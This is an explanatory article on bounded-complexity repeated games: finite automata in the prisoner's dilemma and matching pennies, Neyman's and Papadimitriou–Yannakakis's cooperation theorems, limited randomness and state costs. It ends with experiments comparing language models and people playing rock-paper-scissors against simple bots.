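Whether cooperation is an equilibrium also depends on the choice of machine. Course slides from the University of Illinois, *Rationality and Complexity*, describe tit-for-tat as an equilibrium under the same condition. That is correct if defecting against a cooperator gives 4 points, but not if it gives 5. Against tit-for-tat, a 50-state machine can defect in rounds 50 and 100 and cooperate in all the others. It loses 1 point over rounds 50 and 51, where it gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, and gains 2 points in round 100, for a total of 301 instead of 300. The grim trigger prevents this because it defects in every round after its opponent's first defection.

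The limit of 99 also assumes that machines are deterministic, since randomness can partly replace counting. Suppose a machine has 98 cooperating states and one defecting state. Each time it is in the 98th state, it tosses a coin to decide whether to stay there or start defecting. Against the grim trigger, it first defects in round 99 with probability 1/2, in round 100 with probability 1/4, and never with probability 1/4, for an average of 300.5 points.

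### When only one player can count to the end

If the larger player has at least 100 states and the smaller player at most 97, the two players can cooperate for 99 rounds. They can't cooperate in every round, because the larger player would defect against the grim trigger in round 100.

The smaller player uses the grim trigger. The larger player uses a machine with 99 cooperating states in a row, followed by one defecting state. If the smaller player ever defects, this machine jumps to its defecting state. When the two machines play each other, the larger player gets 99 × 3 + 5 = 302 and the smaller player gets 99 × 3 + 0 = 297.

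The smaller player would like to defect first, but it can do so no later than round 97. Defecting then would earn it only 296, so it does better to accept the loss in round 100. The larger player already earns the most it can against the grim trigger. Neither player can gain by changing its machine, so this is an equilibrium.

With 98 states, the smaller player would defect in round 98 and get 298. The larger player would then want to defect in round 97, the smaller player in round 96, and so on back to the beginning. This agreement fails because the smaller player has one state too many.

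A player with at most 97 states doesn't need to know whether its opponent can count to 100. With the grim trigger, it gets 300 if the opponent can't and 297 if the opponent defects in the last round. Defecting first would get it at most 296 in either case.

The larger player finishes 5 points ahead however long the game is, which is 0.05 per round over 100 rounds and 0.005 over 1,000. Three extra states at the right point are enough for this advantage, but it amounts to only the gain from a single round. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player needs exponentially more states to gain much at all, but it can then win almost every round.

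### Machines with more states than rounds

If both players have 100 states or more, two grim triggers are no longer in equilibrium, because each player would switch to a machine that defects in round 100. Backward induction need not apply in full, though it does in a simpler game that ends as soon as either player defects. In that game, once both players can count to the last round, the only equilibrium is to defect at once.

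In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, play continues after a defection, and the players can make use of this. Neyman's theorem in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* covers machines with far more states than the game has rounds. *Computer Science and Game Theory* states it briefly. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players' limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/k per round.

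For k = 10, each player averages more than 2.9. If a million rounds is long enough for this k, the theorem covers any limits from 4 to 10^60 states. The players know the game completely and care only about their payoffs, so their cooperation does not depend on altruism or confusion about the rules.

In such an equilibrium, each player must use so many of its states for something else that too few are left to count the rounds. This is easiest to see when the machines can send each other messages that don't affect the payoffs, as in Zemel's *Small talk and cooperation* (1989).

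Suppose the game has 100 rounds and each player has 1,000,002 states. In every round, each machine sends a message along with its action. When a player chooses its machine, it draws the opening message at random from a list of a million, and the two players use different lists. From round 2 on, each machine must repeat the message it received in round 1. A machine defects for the rest of the game if the other machine ever defects or sends the wrong message.

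Such a machine needs one opening state, one state for each of the million messages it might receive, and one state for defecting, which together equal the number of states it is allowed.

To defect in round 100 after receiving a particular message, a machine must send that message in rounds 2 to 99 while counting the rounds. This takes 98 states instead of one, so the machine must take 97 states from other messages. If one of those 97 messages arrives, it can't reply correctly. The best it can do is defect from round 2 on, which gives it 3 + 5 + 98 = 106 points instead of 300.

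So the change gains 2 points if one particular message arrives and loses 194 if any of 97 others does. The expected gain is 0.000002 points and the expected loss is about 0.019. Although the machine has ten thousand times as many states as the game has rounds, they are all in use, so it has none free to count the rounds.

Sending a message takes no extra time, so the list of messages can be as long as the players like. The players can therefore use up any number of states this way, and there is no upper limit on the size of machines that can cooperate.

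### Messages made of moves

Without a separate channel, the players must send their messages through their moves. A sequence of 20 moves, each a cooperation or a defection, can carry any of 2^20 messages, or about a million.

The computer scientists Papadimitriou and Yannakakis used this idea in 1994. The University of Illinois slides outline their construction, in which each player draws a random sequence of moves as its "business card":

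1. Each player plays its card.
2. They play the same number of rounds again to even out any difference in score that the cards have caused.
3. They cooperate for a long stretch.
4. Each plays back a combination of the two cards, and they return to step 3.

If either player departs from this pattern, the other defects for the rest of the game.

To combine the cards, a player can cooperate wherever the cards agree and defect wherever they differ. Both players then make the same moves in step 4, so neither gains an advantage. A machine has its own card built in, but it has to store the other player's card to work out the combination. It can't copy its opponent's moves because both players move at the same time.

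For example, suppose each card has 20 moves, steps 3 and 4 together last 1,000 rounds, and the players go through both steps 100 times. During these steps, a machine has to remember the opponent's card and its own place in the sequence. There are about a million possible cards and 1,000 places, so the machine needs about a billion states.

To defect at the end of the game against one card, the machine must also keep count of the 100 repetitions. It then needs 100,000 states for that card instead of 1,000, and must take the other 99,000 from 99 other cards. It gains at most 2 points if the chosen card turns up. If one of the 99 turns up, the machine fails the first playback and both players defect for the remaining 99,000 rounds, so it loses about 196,000 points.

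The playback has to recur for this to work. If the players combined their cards only once, a machine could discard the opponent's card afterwards and use the freed states to count the remaining rounds. Because they combine them repeatedly, a machine that hasn't counted the repetitions can't determine when the card is no longer needed.

This is only a rough count. A complete proof must also show that a machine can't free up states elsewhere, for example by not checking some of its opponent's moves. Neyman thinks the equilibrium in his proof survives even if the machines can randomize during play, but he doesn't prove it.

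The messages lower the players' average payoff, because the players defect in about half of the playback rounds and average only 2 per round there. The table shows how the average payoff in this example changes as the machines grow and the cards get longer.

| States per player, roughly | Moves on each card | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 20 | 2.98 |
| 10^18 | 50 | 2.95 |
| 10^33 | 100 | 2.90 |
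| 3 × 10^153 | 500 | 2.50 |

Each additional move on the card doubles the number of possible cards, and so doubles the number of states needed to store them. The cards are therefore short compared with the game, even for enormous machines.

### How large the machines can be

The length of the cards grows with the logarithm of the number of states. If the number of states is subexponential in the number of rounds, the cards take up a negligible share of a long game. If it is exponential, they take up a fixed fraction of the game, and the players can no longer get payoffs close to 3.

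The limits on the machines stop mattering once the machines are large enough. A machine for a 100-round game never needs more than one state for each sequence of moves its opponent could have made so far. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^99 = 2^100 − 1 such sequences, or about 10^30. A player with this many states can carry out any strategy, including one that remembers every possible card and counts to the end. If both players have this many states, the game is the same as it is for unlimited players, and both defect in every round.

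Neyman (1998), in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, proved that cooperation is possible if one player's limit is subexponential in the number of rounds, as long as both limits grow with the number of rounds. The other player may even be unlimited.

The game between players with 97 and 100 states suggests why. A player that can count to the end gains a little by defecting in the last round, but this doesn't disrupt cooperation in earlier rounds if the other player can't count far enough to defect first. So only the smaller player needs to have its states taken up by messages.

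The 1998 theorem also covers agreements other than steady cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can come as close as they like to any feasible average payoffs that give each of them at least 1. These include the payoffs from the unequal schedule in endless play, about 3.67 for one player and 2 for the other.

In other games, the theorem needs an outcome in which both players do better than under punishment. The smaller player's punishment level is the usual one, while the larger player's is the higher level that applies when its extra states let it predict the punishment.

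Neyman's condition matters in the following game, in which the smaller player chooses the row. The smaller player's payoff comes first.

| | Larger player: left | Larger player: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller player: top** | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Smaller player: bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Playing top and right gives the larger player 3 and leaves the smaller player no worse off. But a larger player that can count to the end will switch to left in the last round, which gives the smaller player 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, the smaller player accepts such a loss because it has gained from all the earlier rounds. In this game it has no reason to accept even one bad round, because it never gets more than 1 and can always secure 1 by choosing bottom. If the larger player has at least 2^T states in a game of T rounds, the only equilibrium payoffs are 1 for each player.

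For players closer in size, Neyman has a result that needs no such condition and holds for every two-player stage game. If the logarithm of the larger player's size is negligible compared with both the smaller player's size and the number of rounds, the equilibrium payoffs of the finitely repeated game approach those of the infinitely repeated game, even though the players know which round is last.

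Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's 1994 theorem falls between Neyman's 1985 and 1998 theorems in generality. The 1985 theorem requires both automata's sizes to be at most some fixed power of the number of rounds, while theirs allows subexponential sizes. According to Neyman, it covers outcomes consisting of a single cell of the stage game's table, such as mutual cooperation, if the cell gives both players more than their punishment levels. They also have a result for some mixtures of cells, but it requires both sizes to be subexponential. The 1998 theorem covers all mixtures and limits only one player's size.

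### Other kinds of limits

These results also hold when complexity is measured by something other than the number of states. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, note that Megiddo and Wigderson extended Neyman's result to Turing machines of limited size in 1986. A Turing machine can write on a tape, so it can store a count without a separate state for each number.

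In *Perceptron versus automaton* (Béal, 2007), one player uses an automaton and the other a perceptron, a very simple neural network. In a repeated game, the perceptron's inputs are past actions. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and chooses one action if the sum is above a threshold and the other if it isn't.

Neither kind of machine can do everything the other can. An automaton needs only two states to cooperate when its opponent has defected an even number of times and defect when the number is odd. No perceptron can do this, because adding up weighted inputs can't separate even numbers from odd ones. But a perceptron can easily check whether its opponent defected in most of the last 20 rounds. An automaton needs more than a thousand states to do so, since it has to remember the order of at least the last ten actions.

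Béal proves that the two players can cooperate in almost every round if their complexity is limited enough. The published version, *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010), adds that the game must be long enough. Like a small automaton, a perceptron that looks back only ten rounds can't defect in round 100 alone, because if both players have cooperated so far, its inputs are the same in round 100 as in round 50.

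The result still holds if the automaton has more states than there are rounds. As with the automata of 97 and 100 states, the players can cooperate even when one of them can count to the last round. Two perceptrons can also cooperate in most rounds, again if their complexity is limited enough.

A limit on computing time can have the same effect. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mor and Rosenschein model a game that lasts for a known number of clock ticks. If a player is still calculating when the clock ticks, it misses its move and both players get nothing for that tick. A player can check whether its opponent cooperated in one tick or less, because this only requires comparing a single bit. To find the last round, it has to compare a counter with the length of the game, and Mor and Rosenschein assume that this number has more bits than a player can compare in one tick.

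Suppose the game lasts 100 ticks and both players use a version of the grim trigger that also punishes missed moves. Even a player that checks its counter only once, in tick 99, gets nothing in that tick, and the opponent defects in tick 100. It scores 98 × 3 + 0 + 1 = 295 points instead of 300. A player therefore loses more points by checking for the last round than it would gain by defecting in it.

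### Are the equilibria contrived?

*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) objects that the equilibria of Neyman and of Papadimitriou and Yannakakis use complicated strategies and large automata, and so don't explain why people cooperate. Mor and Rosenschein similarly write that in most work with automata, the players cooperate only because the pattern of play is complicated enough to use up their machines' capacity, and that these patterns would collapse with any noise.

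This criticism doesn't apply to machines with fewer states than there are rounds. They need only the grim trigger, which has two states and sends no messages. Always defecting is also an equilibrium for machines of every size, so a player still has to decide which of the two equilibria to expect. The table gives the totals for 100 rounds, with the row player's first.

| | Grim trigger | Always defect |
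|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 300, 300 | 99, 104 |
| **Always defect** | 104, 99 | 100, 100 |

Choosing the grim trigger instead of always defecting loses a player only 1 point if the opponent always defects, and gains it 196 points if the opponent also chooses the grim trigger. The grim trigger is therefore the better of the two strategies if the opponent will use it with a probability of more than 1 in 197.

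The objection is much stronger for machines with more states than rounds, because both players must use the same system of cards. If one uses cards of 20 moves and the other cards of 21, they will soon find what looks like a mistake and defect for the rest of the game. A player using the plain grim trigger would start defecting as soon as its opponent's card contained a defection. The theorems don't explain how two players would agree on a system before the first move.

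Noise is also a bigger problem for these machines because they suit long games. Suppose each player misreads 1 move in 10,000. In the example with 20-move cards, the first mistake would come after about 5,000 of the 100,000 rounds on average, and both players would then defect until the end. The grim trigger also defects until the end after one mistake, but in a 100-round game the chance of any misread move is only about 2 percent.

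Mor and Rosenschein's equilibrium also uses the grim trigger, so noise can destroy cooperation there. They suggest that noise would do less damage if players could leave and find a new partner, since a player wouldn't have to spend the rest of the game with an opponent that no longer cooperates.

In *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, another set of course slides, Yue and Mengrui call Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's theorem "fragile" because a larger automaton could get a higher payoff. In the 20-move example, a machine would need about 100 times as many states, or 100 billion, to defect at the end against every possible card. The equilibrium isn't exact for a player with such a machine, but that player would gain at most 2 points on a total of about 298,000. If only one player had such a machine, the other would lose very little, and by the 1998 theorem the players could still come close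 to full cooperation.

Strange opening moves also occur in infinitely repeated games. Muhammad and Joseph study such games when each state in a machine reduces its player's payoff. Two grim triggers never use their defecting states against each other, so each player would gain by dropping that state, which would remove the threat of punishment. Cooperation can survive if both machines first defect for a fixed number of rounds and restart this sequence whenever the other makes a wrong move. Each machine then punishes mistakes with the same states it needs for its opening moves, so a player can't drop them without losing cooperation.

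A more general difficulty is that there are many equilibria. By the 1998 theorem, the equilibria of long games have nearly the same wide range of payoffs as those of endless play, and they include very unequal agreements and defection throughout. The theorem shows that mutual cooperation is consistent with self-interest in a game of known length, but it gives players no reason to expect cooperation rather than another equilibrium.

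## What the theorems assume: fixed machines, free states and a known best reply

The results on machines of unequal size depend on three assumptions. After a player draws its machine, the machine runs deterministically. The model deducts nothing from a player's payoff for the states its machine uses, up to the player's limit. And a player can choose any machine within that limit, however hard it is to find. Changing any of these assumptions changes how much the larger player can gain.

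### Tossing coins during play

As Neyman points out, a machine that may toss a coin in every round needs only one state to secure the value of matching pennies. An opponent with 2^k states does no better against it than one with a single state. If only the machine's transitions may be random, it needs two states, one for heads and one for tails, and tosses a coin after each round to choose between them.

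Randomizing afresh each round also restores the smaller player's threats. In the game with heads, tails and S, an exponentially larger player can predict any repeating cycle of punishments and get 1 per round. But a single state that picks each of the three actions with probability 1/3 holds that player to an expected −1/3 per round, whatever its size. With two more states, the smaller player can enforce the agreement that gives it 1 and the larger player 0.

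Independent randomization is less useful to players who need to coordinate. In Neyman's game where players 1 and 2 punish player 3, they can only hold player 3's payoff down to 5 if they randomize independently. To reach 4, they have to match each other's actions, which takes memory. Neyman notes that the punishment levels of randomizing machines were still unknown for three or more players.

### One guess that decides the game

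Chance matters even more in games like the Big Match, where a single correct prediction is enough to win. Player 1 wants to choose bottom in a round when player 2 chooses right, but it can choose bottom only once, because doing so fixes the payoff forever. The table gives player 1's payoffs.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 1, and play continues | 0, and play continues |
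| **Player 1: bottom** | 0 from now on | 1 from now on |

The value is 1/2 for unlimited players. Neyman reports a result by Mor Amitai that if player 2 has a deterministic machine with n states, player 1 can get a payoff of 1 with only polynomially more states.

Player 1 can do this by first choosing top for 3n rounds. Player 2's machine then receives the same input every time, so it enters a cycle of at most n rounds within the first n. During the other 2n rounds, player 1 records the longest run of lefts between two rights. It then waits for another run of that length and chooses bottom in the next round. Player 2 must choose right in that round, because otherwise the run would be longer than any in its cycle. If player 2 never chooses right, player 1 keeps choosing top and gets 1. This strategy needs a little over 2n³ states, or about 2 million for n = 100, while matching pennies would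 need about 2^100.

So the finding that a polynomial advantage is worth almost nothing applies to games where the larger player has to predict most rounds, while the Big Match requires only one prediction. If player 2 may toss coins during play, a single state that chooses left or right with equal probability holds player 1 to 1/2. Player 2 can do even better if it knows player 1's machine. Amitai also proved that, for any randomizing machine player 1 uses, player 2 has a reply that holds player 1 close to the most player 1 could guarantee with a single state, which is 0 in the Big Match. The number of states in this reply doesn't depend on the size of player 1's machine.

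### When random bits are scarce

A player may have some random bits but not enough for every round. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) showed in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if a player has fewer than (1 − γ)n random bits for n rounds of matching pennies, an unlimited opponent can win at least γ per round on average. If the player has fewer than 900 bits for 1,000 rounds, for example, the opponent can win at least 0.1 per round on average.

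The opponent lists the strategies that the player's random bits could produce and predicts the move that most of the remaining ones would make. An unlimited player can do the same against a k-state machine, using a list of such machines. If a share p of the remaining strategies would make the predicted move, the opponent gains 2p − 1 points in expectation and learns H(p) bits about which strategy it is facing.

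| Share that agree | Expected gain in points | Expected information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

The two numbers always add up to at least 1, so their total over 1,000 rounds is at least 1,000. There are at most 900 bits to learn, so the opponent must win at least 100 points. The player can limit its loss to that amount by tossing coins for 900 rounds and following any fixed pattern for the last 100.

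When a game never ends and is scored by the average payoff per round, a player with a fixed supply of random bits eventually runs out, and an unlimited opponent then wins every round. But if payoffs are discounted so that each round counts 1 percent less than the one before, a player who tosses coins for the first 917 rounds can lose at most 0.01 points in total after that.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended the result to every two-player zero-sum game in which players need to randomize. In these games, the number of random bits required for an equilibrium grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In some games where both sides can gain, a constant number of bits is enough for any number of rounds. This holds if each player has some equilibrium of the stage game that gives it more than its punishment level. The players can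 then follow a fixed schedule for most of the game and randomize only in a few closing rounds, where they are rewarded for having kept to the schedule.

### Stretching a few random bits

The opponent that lists every strategy needs enormous computing time. If both players must choose their moves in polynomial time, a short random seed can replace a long series of coin tosses. A pseudorandom generator stretches the seed into a sequence that no polynomial-time program can distinguish from real coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

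Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Budinich and Fortnow prove that if one-way functions exist, n^δ random bits are enough for an approximate equilibrium in a game of n rounds, for any δ above 0 and n large enough. With δ = 1/2, that would be 1,000 bits for a million rounds. If one-way functions don't exist, Hubáček and colleagues show that an efficient opponent can exploit any player whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They leave open how much the opponent can win.

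A generator also removes the need to store the large table of coin flips that a random cycle requires. The smaller player's wiring holds only a short program, and its working memory holds the generator's current state. Forty bits of memory would be unsafe because an opponent could try all of the possible starting points, about a trillion, but with several hundred bits there are far too many to try.

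Extra computing time can also make up for a lack of random bits. Under stronger assumptions about which problems are hard, Budinich and Fortnow show that a number of random bits proportional to log n is enough for a player that can compute for longer than its opponent. In all these cases, chance or computational difficulty weakens the larger player because it can no longer work out the next move by remembering the past.

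### A charge for every state

In the theorems on unequal machines, a player saves nothing by leaving a state unused. Hernández and Solan (2010), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, instead let each player use a machine of any size but deduct c from the player's average payoff for every state. They compare this to training a salesperson, where longer training prepares the employee for more situations but costs the employer more. They left open whether a zero-sum game would then have a single equilibrium payoff or the result would depend on the players' relative computing power.

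Baskov (2019), in *Equilibrium payoffs in repeated two-player zero-sum games of finite automata*, proved that there is only one such payoff in the limit. As the charge goes to 0, the value of the game with the charge approaches the value of the stage game. Although a small charge lets a player use a very large machine, the opponent can add states too, and it needs far fewer of them to stay unpredictable than the player needs to predict it.

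In matching pennies, if each state carries a charge of one millionth of a point per round, a machine with more than a million states is charged more than the most it could win, which is 1 point per round. A player that expects opponents of up to a million states can use a random cycle of 20,000 coin flips. The charge for its states is 0.02, and by the bound for a random cycle it loses at most √(2 ln 1,000,000 / 20,000), or 0.037, in play. The table repeats the calculation for other charges.

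| Charge per state | Length of cycle | Cost of states | Loss in play, at most | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 750 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 0.232 |
| 0.000001 | 20,000 | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.057 |
| 0.00000001 | 450,000 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.014 |

If each state carries a charge, prediction is worthwhile only against very small machines. At one millionth per state per round, the charge for Neyman's machine of random blocks is about 0.51 per round against an opponent with ten states, and the machine wins about 0.99. Against an opponent with 11 states, it would need 1.2 million states, and the charge would exceed the most it could win. Makarov showed that winning every round in the long run takes at least about 2^k states, so even a better design would soon face the same problem as the opponent grew.

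The charge per state may also differ between the players. If the opponent's charge is a thousand times lower, it can use a billion states. The player with the cycle of 20,000 coins then loses at most 0.066 in total instead of 0.057. As with a difference in size, the opponent gains much only if its charge is exponentially lower. A charge therefore weakens whichever player would otherwise have used the larger machine.

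### Players who prefer simpler machines

When both players can gain, a penalty on states can also rule out agreements. Abreu and Rubinstein (1988) studied players who care about complexity as well as payoff in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. Hernández and Solan (2014), in a later edition of their paper, describe a version of this model in which each player first maximizes its payoff and then prefers the machine with the fewest states among those that earn the same. Players can't choose their machines at random.

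Both players then use the same number of states. The best reply to a known machine with m states never needs more than m states, so a player with a larger machine would switch to a smaller one and leave any additional capacity unused.

This preference also rules out many agreements. One example is the earlier three-round schedule for the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players cooperate twice and player 1 then defects while player 2 cooperates. Player 2 takes the same action in the second and third rounds, so it can combine the states for those rounds. The combined state stays where it is if player 1 cooperates and returns to the start if player 1 defects. This saves a state without changing how the two machines play. But the smaller machine also returns to the start if player 1 defects one round early, so player 1 can defect in every second round and the agreement fails.

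To avoid this, the players must always pair each action of one with the same action of the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which gives both the same payoff, between 1 and 3, or they can take turns exploiting each other, which gives payoffs that add up to 5. The three-round schedule, with payoffs of about 3.67 and 2, fits neither pattern. Abreu and Rubinstein call the effect of adding a preference for simplicity a "striking discontinuity", because even the slightest one removes most of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows.

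Hernández and Solan recover these payoffs by penalizing states and letting players choose their machines at random. They prove that, as the penalty goes to 0, two players can get any feasible payoffs in which each receives more than the lowest payoff the opponent could hold it to with a single known action. That lowest payoff is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the three-round schedule is possible again.

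Their equilibrium has three phases:

1. The players punish each other for a long time, so that neither can save money by dropping its punishing states.
2. They go through a long, fixed sequence of actions, which the paper calls babbling.
3. They repeat the agreed schedule forever, reusing some of the states from the babbling phase.

A reused state is a weak point because it has to accept two different actions from the opponent. The machine is chosen at random, so the opponent doesn't know which states are reused. If states were free, the opponent could build a huge machine to find them. A charge for states protects the agreement by making the opponent lose more from this search than it gains.

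The theorem doesn't apply to matching pennies, because a player who knows the opponent's coin can always win 1, and the two players can't both get more than 1. Baskov's result covers this case.

### Finding the best reply

A count of states also leaves out the work of finding a good machine. This is easy against one known machine. A player can draw the opponent's k states as points, with an arrow from each point for each action the player can take, labelled with the player's payoff. The player then looks for the reachable loop with the highest average payoff. With two actions there are 2k arrows, and a standard method takes a number of steps roughly proportional to k × 2k, which is 2 million for k = 1,000.

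Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, proved that computing a best-response automaton takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players but becomes difficult if that number can grow. Each additional opponent multiplies the number of combined states. Three opponents with 100 states each have a million combined states, and ten have 10^20.

Nachbar and Zame point out in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that every finite machine has a best reply that is also a finite machine, but that even in this easy case there may be no method a finite machine can use to find it. A Turing machine can always find it. The model therefore relies on a designer more capable than the machine it designs.

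Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996), in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, cite a result by Papadimitriou that finding the best machine gets harder as the limit on its states gets tighter. A player with at least as many states as its opponent can follow the best loop, but one with fewer may have to search for a smaller machine that does nearly as well. This weakens the smaller player only when it knows its opponent's machine.

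The larger player's problem is harder when its opponent chooses a machine at random. Its reply must do well on average against many possible machines, and its early moves affect both its payoff and what it learns. If it has to track which state each of N candidate machines with k states would be in, there are up to k^N combinations. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, proved that a best reply to a random choice of machine cannot, in general, be found in polynomial time. Even checking whether a given machine is a best reply is difficult.

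Ben-Porath also shows that both problems can be solved in polynomial time if the number of possible machines is known in advance, for example because the opponent's size is limited. This is of limited help, since there can be about 10^17 different strategies with only ten states. By contrast, the smaller player can design its random cycle with k coin tosses and no search.

Neyman's machine of random blocks also avoids the search, because the larger player only has to draw the guesses, but it has to draw exponentially many. Mor and colleagues object to large machines of this kind. They describe an "instant learning machine" that has a branch for every opponent it could face and the best reply at the end of each. They argue that building it would take far too long and that the finished machine would replace learning with a table of answers.

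### Learning an unknown machine

A player can instead use a learning program that works out a good reply during play. Fortnow and Whang showed that this can be quick in matching pennies but slow in the prisoner's dilemma, where a machine may give a reward only after the opponent finds one particular sequence of moves. In *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries*, Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1995) studied which other machines a program can learn to play well against in polynomial time.

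Some machines with a huge number of states are easy to learn. In a game that Freund and colleagues call contract, each player chooses 0 or 1, and the learner gets 1 point only if both choose 1. One type of opponent rewards sacrifices, which are rounds where the opponent chose 1 but the learner chose 0. It chooses 1 only if there was a sacrifice a certain number of rounds ago, such as three or seven. The number of states this opponent needs can grow exponentially with the number of rounds it looks back, so looking back 20 rounds could require a huge number of states.

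The learner first chooses 0 until the sacrifices come at regular intervals, which takes at most 20³ = 8,000 rounds. It then alternates between making sacrifices and collecting points, and gets at least half the best possible payoff. Always choosing 1 would earn a few points, but the opponent would stop cooperating once the rounds it checks contained no sacrifice.

A short rule can also be very hard to learn. Freund and colleagues note that an opponent could choose its moves by applying a pseudorandom function to the recent history. The opponent's program would be small, but an efficient learner couldn't predict its moves even in matching pennies.

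Randomness also makes learning harder. Suppose a machine chooses its action in each state by tossing that state's own biased coin, while the moves between states remain deterministic. A player that knows the machine can still find the best loop efficiently, but one that doesn't can need exponential time to learn to play well, even in matching pennies. For example, the matching-pennies counterpart of Fortnow and Whang's prisoner's dilemma machine tosses a fair coin in every round until the opponent has played one particular sequence of actions, and then always shows heads. Until the opponent finds that sequence, it can only break even on average.

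Freund and colleagues prove that a program can learn efficiently if no state is this hard to reach, meaning that a player who picks actions at random will probably visit every state within a polynomial number of rounds. The program can't see which state the machine is in, so it repeats the same sequence of actions many times. The machine must eventually return to the same state every few repetitions, and the program compares its observations at different intervals until it has reliable estimates of the coins. It then plays the best loop it has found.

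If a machine moves between states at random, finding a best reply can be hard even for a player who knows the machine's full design. Freund and colleagues prove that estimating the best possible payoff against such a machine is PSPACE-complete, even if a small error is allowed. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and computer scientists expect them to take exponential time in general. A larger player may therefore fail to exploit a small machine that it knows completely.

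When both sides can gain, being hard to learn can also hurt the smaller player. Mor and colleagues describe a machine for the prisoner's dilemma that uses half its states for an agreement and the other half for a punishment that ends only after the right sequence of moves. If the machine has 40 states, an opponent that doesn't know the agreement has about a 1 in a million chance of following it by luck. Otherwise the opponent triggers the punishment and has to search for the sequence that ends it. During that search, the machine's owner also goes without the payoff from the agreement.

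Mor and colleagues therefore look for machines that support an agreement in the simplest way. These machines group similar rounds together and use a punishment that doesn't vary. Fewer than 24Q³ such machines have Q states (about 1.5 million for Q = 40), and an opponent can learn in polynomial time which one it is facing. A player that wants its opponent to find the agreement has a reason to choose one of these machines even if it has enough states for a more complicated one.

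## Whether stronger AI models exploit weaker ones in experiments

The theorems compare players who can each choose any machine up to a given number of states. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work out their moves during play, and nobody knows how many states their strategies have. In most experiments with repeated games, the prompt for each move contains the full record of past rounds, so strong and weak models receive the same history.

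Language models also choose their words partly at random, unlike the deterministic machines in the theorems. A weaker model that could use this randomness to pick each action with equal probability in every round would break even on average at matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors against any opponent.

### Playing against small programs

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how four language models and 411 people played rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots, and each model played every bot 20 times. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

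Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule 90 percent of the time and play at random otherwise. One always plays the move that would beat its own last move, so it cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Another copies its opponent's last move. Two change their move according to whether they won, lost or tied. Without the random moves, six of the seven bots need only three states, one for each move. The seventh bot's rule also depends on how it last changed its move, so it needs up to nine states.

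*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) reports people's win rates against these bots. A player who chooses at random wins a third of the rounds, and one who knows the bot's rule can win about 90 percent.

| Bots | What the next move depends on | States, without the noise | People's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simplest | the bot's or the opponent's last move | 3 | 57.9% to 66.5% |
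| Two harder | the bot's last move and the last result | 3 | 39.7% and 41.3% |
| Hardest | the bot's last two moves and the last result | up to 9 | 34.1% |

The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people and spotted the patterns sooner. Their lead was clearest against the two harder bots, where GPT OSS 120B did about as well as chance. Against the hardest bot, all four models and the people stayed close to chance.

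A lack of memory doesn't explain this failure. By the formula for Neyman's machine of random blocks, about 8 million states are enough to predict almost any deterministic nine-state machine in rock-paper-scissors. That many states take 23 bits of memory, and a record of 300 rounds contains up to about 950 bits. Neyman's machine would need far more than 300 rounds, but a player could predict this bot sooner by keeping a separate tally for each of the nine combinations of last result and last change of move. Each combination would come up about 33 times on average, which is enough to identify the rule despite the noise. The models had the record and enough time to do this, but didn't find the right combinations to count.

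The other eight bots try to exploit their opponent by counting patterns in its moves and playing the move that beats the one they expect next. Against the two hardest of these, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of the rounds, so they would have done better choosing at random. The three stronger models won slightly more than a third. The most elaborate of these bots keep only 27 counts, yet they exploited a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

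Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes programs and improves them step by step, to search for short programs that predict each player's moves. Each program they selected contains a table for forecasting the opponent, but the tables differ in size.

| Player | What the forecasting table tracks | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | how often the opponent has made each move | 3 |
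| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | how often each move has followed the opponent's last one | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | how often each move has followed the opponent's last two | 27 |

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring a difference in memory between players. Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger models' success to these larger tables, but warn that the programs are hypotheses about behaviour and may not match what happens inside a model. Going from nine entries to 27 seems to matter little, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 played so alike that a program fitted to one could predict the others' moves almost equally well.

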